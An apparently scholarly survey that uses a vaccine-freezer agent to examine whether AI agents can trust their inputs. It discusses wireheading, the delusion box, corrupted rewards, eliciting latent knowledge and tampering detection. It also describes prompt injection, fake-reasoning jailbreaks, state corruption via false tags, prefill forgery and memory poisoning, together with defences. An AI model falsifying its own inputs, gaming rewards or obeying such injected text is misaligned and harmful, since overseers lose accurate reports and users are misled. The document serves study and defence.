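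Putnam's argument is weakest for someone who used to be connected to the world. If scientists put a person's brain in a vat last night, that person's word "vat" still refers to real vats this morning, so the thought "I am a brain in a vat" would be true. A language model that runs in a simulation after training on human text is in a similar position. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that such training can connect its words to things, the model can think, correctly, that its freezer is simulated. Putnam's argument then gives no reassurance, and it becomes weaker the better the model's words are connected to the world.

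A long stay in the simulation might eventually change what an agent's words refer to. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a person unknowingly moves to a planet where a different liquid looks like water. After many years, their word "water" may come to refer to that liquid. Such a change seems less likely for a model that no longer learns after training and starts each task with the same associations.

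David Chalmers argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022) that if people have always lived in a complete simulation, they are mostly not deceived. Their tables and freezers exist, but the physics of these objects is based on computation, much as the objects might otherwise be based on quantum physics. Their belief that a freezer is cold would then be true of a real, digital freezer, and their experiences could track its temperature.

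This may be correct, but Chalmers doesn't extend it to people who entered the simulation recently. Their words still refer to things in the world they came from, so many of their beliefs about their present surroundings are false. He also treats a simulation of a limited area separately, because it leaves out distant places that people have beliefs about.

The simulated freezer has both weaknesses. The agent learned about vaccine from people who made and used it, and the program simulates only one freezer. Even if we call this freezer real, it contains no vaccine, so the agent is wrong if it believes it is protecting doses for patients in a clinic. Chalmers's view would help more with an agent that had only ever existed in one simulated world, such as a program trained only on a game, if its internal states were about the game's objects in the first place.

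### Doubt about one channel and doubt about all of them

None of these replies gives an agent a test that would detect a perfect deception covering all its inputs. The possibility of such a deception raises *global* doubt, which differs from *local* doubt about one channel. An agent can often settle local doubt by relying on other channels. If it suspects the logger, a nurse can read a glass thermometer, and if it suspects the thermometer, a laboratory can calibrate it. Alston compares securing a belief to tying something down with a rope. People can secure any particular belief as firmly as they like, but they can't also tie down that rope, the rope that holds it, and so on.

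A local check can be useful even though it depends on something unchecked. An agent deciding whether to move the vaccine needs to know whether the logger is more likely to be wrong than the thermometer. Evidence about this logger, such as a frozen timestamp or a swapped serial number, helps it decide. The possibility that everything is fake gives it no reason to trust one instrument over the other, since a perfect fake would make both read exactly as they would in a real cold store.

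Whether a doubt is local or global can depend on the observer. If an agent receives everything through one program, doubt about that program is global for the agent but local for an engineer who can inspect the program and walk into the cold store.

### What the designers know

This difference affects which philosophical positions apply to an artificial agent. Theories of human perception usually assume that no outside observer knows better than people do how their senses are connected to the world. An AI agent's designers, however, may know exactly which probe a line comes from, or that there is no probe.

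Externalism applies well to AI agents. A mechanic can check Roxanne's gauge by measuring the fuel in the tank, and a designer can check the agent's feed with a separate thermometer. If the feed is reliable, the agent may know the temperature, and the designers may know that it does, even though the agent can't show it. Channel conditions apply too, since the designers can keep the cable and software fixed. But they can also replace the live feed with a simulation without telling the agent, which will then form false beliefs by trusting the feed as it did before.

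Dogmatism applies less well to AI agents. It starts from experiences, which language models may not have, and a written temperature is too much like a gauge reading to give immediate justification. Designing an agent to believe its inputs by default wouldn't by itself justify those beliefs.

Wright's entitlement fits a person's trust in their senses better than an agent's trust in a particular feed. If developers often test agents on simulated feeds and the agent has learned this, it has some reason to think its own feed may be false. Its designers can also justify the assumption that the feed is live, for example by inspecting the wiring, with more secure evidence than the agent has. An agent might still be entitled to assume that not all of its inputs are fake, but it wouldn't know which ones to act on.

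The agent still needs a sensible prior. *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor 2026) suggests that reliabilism could help explain which priors are reasonable, a long-standing problem for Bayesians. For an AI agent, one could take this to mean that a good prior leads to accurate beliefs in the situations the agent actually meets. Designers can count how many of the agent's tasks are live, while someone wondering whether they are dreaming can't similarly count how often they are awake.

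The count of live tasks has to cover tasks like the one the agent is facing. Suppose 80% of an agent's training tasks were live, but 90% of the freezer alarms were exercises. A prior of 80% would be accurate for its training tasks overall but badly wrong for those alarms. If the clinic then uses the agent only with a real freezer, it would be just as wrong for the agent to expect 90% of alarms to be exercises. The designers would know that the agent's situation had changed, but unless they had prepared it for this in training, they could inform it only by sending another input.

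## Agents that gain by accepting or producing false inputs

An agent that can check its feed may have no reason to. Suppose the freezer agent earns a reward of 1 for every hour the line is within range, and it suspects that the feed is a replay. The replay already earns it the maximum. If a test exposed the replay, the staff would restore the live feed, and the agent would lose reward whenever the freezer failed. If its reward depended on the vaccine's actual temperature, the same test could be very valuable.

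Such an agent might also produce false inputs itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. A less drastic way an agent can gain is by reading ambiguous evidence as favourable to its task, which is one issue in the 2026 incidents with Claude models.

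### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent that runs any program the agent gives it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d. If the world sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

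o = d(oᵉ).

Ring and Orseau compare four idealized learners that consider every computable environment and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The agents differ in what they value and how they weigh the future. Each can use a function, d, to alter its inputs, but at first d passes everything on unchanged.

A *reward-seeking* agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the box can always supply a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

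P > 1/(2 − r̄),

if not sooner. With an honest average of 0.8, the threshold is about 83%, and an agent that has explored its surroundings could become that confident. It needs to falsify only the reward, so it can go on receiving accurate information about everything else.

A *goal-seeking* agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose its goal is a reading of −20.0 °C. Cooling takes five steps to produce this reading, and the box can display it in one. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2¹⁻⁵, or 1/16.

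A *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility for each input it predicts correctly. It will program the box to send an easily predictable sequence, because it might fail to predict inputs from the real world.

Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more possible environments, and it learns nothing about the world from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves as designed. It would still be a poor choice for protecting the vaccine, because it has no reason to keep the freezer cold and might learn more by letting it warm up.

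They present these results as arguments rather than complete proofs. In a second version, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they analyse, a reward-seeking agent with a box acts like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. It would have reason to verify a report that someone was about to switch it off, but not to verify the freezer's temperature.

### Utility defined on a model of the world

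Researchers call this kind of behaviour *wireheading*, after rats that neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed avoiding it by defining utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model instead of from the observations.

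In his first example, the environment has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At each step they change as follows:

- s becomes "r or v, but not both" with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise;
- r takes the previous value of s;
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent observes s and v, and gets utility for correctly stating r. It can overwrite its observations, which serves as its delusion box. During a training period, it learns how the variables change and what overwriting does. It can then predict that overwriting its observations would leave it guessing r from old information. After 100 steps, there is only a 37% chance that the environment has followed the usual rule throughout. The agent expects to make more mistakes if it overwrites its observations, so it leaves them unchanged.

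This gives the agent a reason to maintain an accurate input. Hibbard notes that the reason disappears if the environment is deterministic, because an agent that has learned the rules and the current state can calculate everything else without observing it. He also acknowledges that he argues from examples, without a general proof. The designer must describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description must match something in that model. A utility function about "the vaccine" fails if nothing in the agent's model fits the word.

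A more serious difficulty is that the agent learns its model from the same inputs. Hibbard's agent can discover the hidden variables because it controls the box. When it stops overwriting its observations, the old sequence usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, which shows that something continued in the background. But suppose someone else had connected the freezer agent to a simulation from the beginning. Its model would then describe the simulation, and "the vaccine's temperature" would refer to a number in the program. The agent would not want to deceive itself, but it would still protect that number rather than a real vaccine.

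An agent's judgment of a plan also depends on which model it uses. With its present model, it can recognize that falsifying the readings would leave the real vaccine warm. If it uses the model it expects to have afterwards, the plan could look good, because the false readings could make that model show a cold freezer. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore counts subverting evidence as wireheading, along with subverting reward.

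*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a note defending the proposal, acknowledges that it requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair defence of the proposal as a cure for wireheading, but an agent with a spoofed feed has this kind of inaccurate model.

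### Learning from corrupted rewards

An agent might try to work out its true reward from reports it knows could be false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied when this is possible. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C_s turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

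In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the sensor reads 1 whatever the true reward is.

They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for its actual environment. Let M be a class of environments that allows every possible reward function and corruption function. For any policy π, starting state s₀ and time t, they prove that

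Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t),

where Reg is the worst-case regret over M and the maximum is over all policies π′. Even the best policy can therefore do no more than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one. This is called a *no-free-lunch* result, because no policy can do well without some assumption about the corruption.

A robot that can work in three rooms illustrates the proof. It observes an hourly reward of 1 in the cold store, 0 in the corridor and 1 in the office. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and a fault in the office produces the false 1. In another possible environment, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and different faults produce the same observations. The robot can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over 100 hours, its true rewards in the two must add up to 100, for example 70 in one and 30 in the other. Ignoring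 travel time, the best policy for either environment would earn 100, so the robot's regret is at least 50 in one of them, which is half the regret of the worst policy.

Suppose the robot knows that at most one room is corrupt. Four possibilities remain for the cold store, corridor and office: (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). It still doesn't know whether the office is worth visiting. Everitt and colleagues show that even with a limit on corruption, an agent trying to maximize true reward can do very badly. If at least two of n unprotected states may be corrupt, there are otherwise easy environments where its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, as does that of an agent that maximizes observed reward. With ten such states, that limit is 0.9.

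The problem is that the robot learns the reward of a room only while it is there, so nothing can contradict a false report from the office. Everitt and colleagues' remedy, *decoupled* feedback, lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. A supervisor might, for example, send the robot evaluations of all three rooms wherever it is:

| Robot's location | Reported reward: cold store | Reported reward: corridor | Reported reward: office |
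|---|---|---|---|
| Cold store | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Office | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the supervisor, the robot would see only the diagonal of the table, 1, 0 and 1. With the full table, it can infer that the office is worth 0, because a true value of 1 would mean that the reports received in both other rooms were false. In general, when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 1, that means three states, just as an agent needs three thermometers if one may give a false reading.

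This works for faults that depend on the robot's location. If the supervisor is wrong about the office, or someone controls the program that delivers all the evaluations, the last column could contain three false 1s. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without a limit on corruption, an agent can't distinguish completely honest reports from consistently false ones. The agent also has to use the reports as evidence about the true reward. An agent that values the reported number itself would still have a reason to stay in the office.

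They also consider making the agent choose partly at random among states with high observed rewards, instead of always choosing the state with the highest. This can limit the damage when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### A diamond on camera

A model that predicts sensor readings may contain information about tampering even if its outputs never show it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how people could extract that information. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others might replace it with a fake or make the camera show the diamond after it is gone.

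Christiano and colleagues argue that a model that accurately predicts footage from a tampered camera in a vault must in some sense represent the tampering. This requires it to represent what is in the vault separately from what the camera shows. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) makes a similar distinction formally, using one variable for a quantity's actual value and another for its readout. A measurement anomaly changes only the readout, so anything that depends on the actual value is unaffected. A mechanistic anomaly changes the process that produces the actual value, so its effects can spread to whatever depends on that value.

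The argument about the predictor depends on the predictor having relevant evidence. It receives the planned actions, and may be able to infer from them that the camera will stop showing the room. If a real diamond and a fake feed gave the same observations after every possible sequence of actions, training would not push the predictor to represent them differently, and nobody could then extract from its internal state whether the diamond was real.

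If the predictor does know, the next step is to train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The *direct translator* finds out what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
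- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

When people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers, so training does not directly favour the translator. If people make even a few mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better. It will report that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would convince a person.

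*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) turns this into a formal result. It defines an answer as *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own beliefs. In the paper's example, an agent answers questions about the weather from station reports, and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". Its best answer is then an estimate based on the other measurements or on what is usual. An agent that didn't know about the jam could honestly answer "no wind" and be wrong. Honest answers would show people what the agent believes about its inputs, but wouldn't verify those beliefs.

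Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about agents that perform optimally under every change in the conditions considered:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent will give the answers the evaluator would believe, and so be dishonest.
2. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent, provided that the method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training.

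The second theorem doesn't show how likely this is or rule out methods that examine the model's internal state as well as its behaviour. The proofs assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. This avoids the problem of matching a model's concepts to human ones, which Christiano and colleagues consider central.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it during use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This gives the model more information about why its training answers differ. But nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model could still learn to imitate a very good but fallible one.

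### Looking for tampering inside a model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four early tests of whether a model's internal state can reveal false measurements. Each case has a description of what happened, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. When all the measurements are positive, the case is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. One test uses short programs that may remove a diamond from a virtual vault, with three measurements of whether the diamond is still there.

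The detector gets a *trusted* set of simple cases in which the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* set in which some measurements are wrong, but it isn't told which ones. Its score is the *AUROC*, which here is the probability that it rates a random real positive as more likely to be real than a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

One method starts from a language model trained to predict the measurements. Researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, which often means that something has tampered with some of them. The researchers then use the probe on cases where all the measurements are positive, hoping that successful tampering leaves similar traces in the activations.

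On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Probing for tampering worked best on stories about an AI with a profit target, but was far from perfect. In judging whether code was correct, the simple baselines beat the new techniques. The language model also had trouble predicting the measurements on this task, so it may not have represented the relevant facts well. Roger and colleagues wrote the false measurements into the data rather than training a system to tamper, and they call some of the tests very artificial.

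*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is more general. It looks for unusual causes inside the model even when the output seems normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. Each detector learned what the activations normally look like on easy Alice questions, then had to identify the Bob cases among harder questions with new names. Some detectors measured how far the activations were from their usual average relative to their normal spread, much as a freezer detector scales its residuals.

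In Johnston and colleagues' main comparison, the most successful method, which could also use unlabelled test cases, had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B and 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores were 0.93 and 0.81 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, so the activations contained information about the cause that the answer did not. But many scores for Llama were close to chance outside arithmetic, and no detector worked for every model and task. Part of the earlier success probably came from recognizing the names. When Johnston and colleagues used 32 names instead of two, detection with one standard method improved on only one dataset.

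*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models trained to keep secrets, and found that several techniques helped auditors uncover the secrets. Some techniques used only the models' answers, while others examined the models' internal states.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used models that already give false or incomplete answers on censored topics. GPT-4.1 Mini, the uncensored reference, scored 94.0% for honesty. Qwen3-32B scored 42.8% under ordinary questioning and 62.9% when the researchers had it continue a text instead. The same change raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 17.2% to 34.8%, so a model can hold more accurate information than it normally reports. The researchers could score these answers because they already knew the facts. If a vault's camera had been tampered with, people would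 need the model's answer because they had no other way to tell whether the diamond was there.

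## How language-model agents lose track of who wrote their input

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, called its *context*. For the freezer agent, this might include the clinic's standing instructions, a nurse's question, the agent's own earlier commands, and the line "-18.2 °C" from the logger. A program joins these parts and inserts tokens called *role markers* to show where each one begins. For example, one marker opens the nurse's message and another opens the logger's reading.

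*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes where role markers came from. Early language models continued the text they received, so a model given "What is 1+1?" might have written "What is 2+2?". People got answers by putting "User:" before a question and "Assistant:" after it. Developers later replaced these words with special tokens that their software inserts, and added more roles as they needed them. The paper considers five: system instructions, user messages, the model's private reasoning, its answers, and the results of tools such as web browsers and sensors.

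A role marker is a convention and doesn't prove where text came from. Well-designed software converts any imitation marker in a web page into ordinary tokens, so the page's author can't insert a real one. But the model can't check a marker the way it could, in principle, check a logger's signature, because the marker contains no secret. The program that delivers all of the agent's inputs also writes the markers, so whoever controls that program can present any text as the nurse's.

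Even a genuine marker records only where the program put the text. One tool result might contain a news article, an advertisement and readers' comments, all after the same marker.

### What training teaches models about roles

Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), its models should prioritize system instructions, then the product developer's, then the user's, then any in tool results. If a web page contains a malicious instruction, the model should ignore it.

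To teach this ranking, OpenAI generated conversations in which a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the answer follows the rule, and the model receives a reward if it does. With this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini improved from 0.83 to 0.95 on a test of conflicts between developers and users. Its score stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer instructions, and its answers won slightly fewer comparisons with an older model's.

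These scores measure a model's behavior and don't show whether it keeps track of who wrote the text. Ye and colleagues studied this tracking inside four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They put the same passages of web text after each of the five role markers and trained probes to identify the preceding marker from the model's activations. Since the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

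Ye and colleagues then used the probes on a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe for reasoning gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's. The models seemed to identify their reasoning mainly by its style.

A model can therefore trust outside text that imitates this style as it trusts its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues had a language model write fake reasoning in favour of harmful requests, and added it to user messages. Six OpenAI models complied with about 60% of these requests, although they had refused nearly all of them without the fake reasoning. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the same arguments in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

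Role markers had some effect, so Ye and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that, to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it. In one model, moving user-style text from a user marker to a tool marker lowered the probe's estimate of the probability that the text was the user's from 99.7% to 87.6%. Rewriting the arguments changed their wording as well as the probe's result, so the wording may have affected compliance in other ways. But the probes were useful for predicting which attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, 2% succeeded in the group where the planted command scored as least like the user's text, compared with 70% in the group where it scored as most like it.

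### Obeying a false instruction and believing a false fact

In a *prompt injection*, the agent obeys an instruction that someone has put in outside text, such as a web page that tells the freezer agent to switch off the compressor. In *state corruption*, someone puts in a false claim about the environment instead of an instruction, and the agent believes it. For example, the freezer agent might ignore an alarm because a web page falsely says that the manufacturer has raised the vaccine's upper limit to −5 °C.

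*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) illustrates the difference with a food order. A user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform lists Honest Bowl with a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles with 3.9. Each restaurant can write its own tags, which are meant to describe its food.

Suppose the owner of Attacker Noodles writes in a tag that the agent must ignore other restaurants and order there. A second model that reviews the agent's actions can see that the order came from an instruction in the listing, so it blocks the order. If the owner instead writes that the platform has updated the restaurant's rating to 4.9, the agent believes this and orders from Attacker Noodles. The reviewer approves the order because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant.

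Kariyappa and colleagues see the tag's lack of authority as the problem. Only the platform can set a platform rating, so the tag would exceed its role even if the rating really had risen to 4.9.

### Screening each part of a tool result

Kariyappa and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, designed PIPES to screen tool results before an agent reads them. It makes two checks:

- *Prior consistency*: is this the kind of information one would expect in this part of the result?
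- *Provenance hierarchy*: does information from a lower-ranked source contradict or override information from a higher-ranked one?

The false tag fails both, because it doesn't describe food and it contradicts the platform's own rating field, which shows 3.9. A tag doesn't fail just because it comes from a low-ranked source, so an ordinary tag from the same restaurant would pass.

For listings with fixed fields, a program checks numbers and other strictly formatted values, which PIPES then treats as trusted facts. A language model checks the free text against a description of what each field may contain and who controls it. Emails and web pages can be about almost anything, so the model also checks them against what the agent was doing. If the agent opened an inbox to get a login code from GitHub, a code in an email from GitHub fits that task, but PIPES would flag a supposed GitHub code from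 any other sender.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES with 195 attacks in six sets of tasks, such as ordering deliveries, booking travel and managing software projects. Another language model acted as the attacker. It could rewrite only one piece of text in a tool result, but it had ten attempts and could see the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdicts after each failure. It started from scratch against each defence. In the tests, PIPES removed every item that failed a check.

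The other defences were a reviewer that checks the agent's actions; PromptArmor, which removes text that looks like a planted instruction; and DRIFT, which also plans the agent's permitted actions in advance. The table gives averages over the six sets, and its last column shows how well the agent did its tasks when nobody was attacking.

| Defence | Attack success: Gemma 4 31B | Attack success: GPT-5.6 Luna | Normal task score: Gemma 4 31B |
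|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 21.6% | 90.6% |
| Action reviewer | 21.0% | 14.8% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 10.7% | 91.2% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 7.1% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 1.1% | 92.5% |

PIPES clearly did best in this test, but its true failure rates could be higher than measured. Three of the sets had only 20 attacks each, and a defence that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of stopping 20 attacks in a row. Gemma also played the attacker throughout, and a more capable attacker might have succeeded more often.

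The choice of attacks also favored PIPES. In the three sets with fixed fields, Kariyappa and colleagues left out any attack whose aim could be justified by information that belonged in the field. They acknowledge that PIPES checks whether a source may make a claim, not whether the claim is true. For example, the restaurant's owner could tag very spicy noodles as "mild", and PIPES would probably accept this because a tag is the right place for that information.

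PIPES also needs a description of who controls each field. Kariyappa and colleagues expect tool developers to publish these descriptions, but for their tests they had to prepare them from documentation and harmless examples. For emails, PIPES relies on the mail application to authenticate the sender. Kariyappa and colleagues leave compromised tools and false provenance data to future work, so the field descriptions and the authenticated sender are trust anchors.

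PIPES would accept all five freezer feeds, because each puts a plausible temperature in the temperature field. If it treated that field as a trusted number, it might remove a nurse's note that the vaccine felt warm, because the note contradicts the reading.

### Keeping provenance outside the text

Some designs record where information came from in a form that the writer of a web page can't imitate. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes one such design, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, reads outside text and extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks that record against security rules before any action.

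For the noodle order, the program might fetch the listing, pick the restaurant with the highest number in the rating field, and place the order. A tag could not then add a step or change the rating. But if the program had the second model read the whole listing and name the best-rated restaurant, the false tag could still change the answer. The software would record that the answer depended on text from a merchant, and a suitable rule could make it ask the user before ordering. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence.

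Fides, by Manuel Costa and colleagues (2025), similarly labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness. DRIFT uses some of the same ideas, and its lower task scores suggest that such restrictions can make agents complete fewer tasks. In the three task sets with open-ended content, Gemma averaged 81.7% with DRIFT and 100% with PIPES.

Other researchers change how the model represents text. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and normally a word gets the same numbers whether it's part of an instruction or a web page. ASIDE, from Egor Zverev and colleagues, changes these numbers in a fixed way for every token that the software classes as data. The word "order" on a web page then gets different numbers from the same word in a user's request, whatever the style of the text. Zverev and colleagues report that ASIDE separated instructions from data much better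 without making the model less capable. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2025) adds numbers that represent the text's priority.

This addresses the weakness that Ye and colleagues found, since a web page's author can't choose how the software classifies the page. It should help more against prompt injection than against state corruption. The false rating and the true one are both data, so the agent can't use the distinction between data and instructions to decide which to believe.

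### What developers tell their models to trust

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says Claude should give weight to instructions from its *principals*, which are Anthropic, the companies that build products with Claude, and users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that they are there but not simply obey them. When one copy of Claude gives work to other copies, the results they send back are also conversational inputs.

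Under the constitution, Claude should use judgment about factual claims. It may trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there's clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. It should also assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic, and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company.

OpenAI's similar framework, the Chain of Command, ranks instructions by authority to determine which the model should follow when they conflict. A model can apply these rankings correctly only if it knows where each instruction came from. It can easily dismiss a message falsely attributed to Anthropic if the message arrives in a web page. But if someone put the same message after the marker for system instructions, a model that trusted the marker would be misled, even if the marker correctly showed where the message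 was placed.

Ranking sources by whose instructions take priority also doesn't rank them by how reliable their information is. The user has the authority to decide whether to move the vaccine, but the thermometer may be a better source for the vaccine's temperature.

### Words that the model did not write

A model's context also includes its earlier answers, which the program that assembles the context can change. Developers sometimes do this openly by writing the beginning of an answer, called a *prefill*, for the model to continue. Before relying on an earlier answer, a model therefore has to consider whether it wrote that answer.

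Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could tell when an answer attributed to them was not their own. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to give that answer, it usually responded that the word was an accident.

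The model could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and considering what it would have said. To test whether it instead used a trace of its earlier intention, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with the word "bread". He then added this pattern to the model's activations for the original sentence, as if the model had been thinking about bread before it answered. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason for it.

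Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Neither adding the pattern for a different word nor adding the right pattern only after the inserted word had the same effect. This suggests the model was comparing the word with something it had represented earlier. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. He calls such abilities "highly unreliable" in current models.

The comparison gives a model a second source of information about its own past, which someone who edits only the text doesn't control. But anyone who runs the model can also change its activations, as Lindsey did, and make them match the edited text.

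G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model. They asked it to think of a food and describe it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model could usually report that someone else had started the answer. A model stores some of its internal results for each token for later use. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the question with those from a request to describe haggis, and left the answer unchanged. Before the change, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone else had started the answer, across five subjects including food and sport. After it, the probability fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

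The model also showed a less direct sign of recognizing its own text. It predicted the next word with more confidence when continuing its own writing than when continuing another model's. Part of this effect came from how surprising each new word was. But changing only the part of the activations representing surprise had no effect on whether the model reported a prefill, so its reports seem to come from a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey didn't test agents, whose own words alternate with large amounts of outside text.

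### How often models notice

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models notice such changes. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own.

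Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text as inserted. With the most helpful prompts, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. But warning models about possible insertions before they answered also made them flag more of their own text as inserted.

A model can also go back to its usual answer without reporting an insertion. In one example, the inserted text praised blockbuster games, and Opus 4.5 then said it would choose indie games. When text was inserted in its reasoning, it returned to its own preference 48.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that a change of style mainly affected whether models reported the insertion, while a conflict with a model's preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

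These cues can mislead a model. In one test, the software that reloaded conversations left hidden formatting in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited it as a reason for thinking the messages weren't its own. Some models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming work it saw, including most of its own successes, so it would have scored well on a test that contained only other models' work.

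For this reason, another result is hard to interpret. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted messages that described harmful actions, but Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of such messages from the model for comparison. In matched conversations with and without a replaced message, several models could tell the difference better than chance when asked, but models asked only to continue almost never mentioned the replacement. An agent might therefore act on a forged command in its history that it could have recognized if asked.

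Models can sometimes detect changes to their activations as well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that when researchers added the activation pattern for a concept and asked whether anything was there, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. It also cites work by Rivera and Africa in which extra training raised detection in some models to as much as 95.5%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that when the experiment was repeated with large open models, they could detect a change but could not identify it, and would then make up an answer.

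### False memories

Many agents save notes to use in later tasks, so a false claim can affect an agent long after the web page or message that contained it is gone. Planting a false claim in these notes is called *memory poisoning*. Suppose someone gets the freezer agent to save a false email address for the clinic's manager. Weeks later, the agent could send a confidential report to that address, even though nothing in its current inputs is suspicious.

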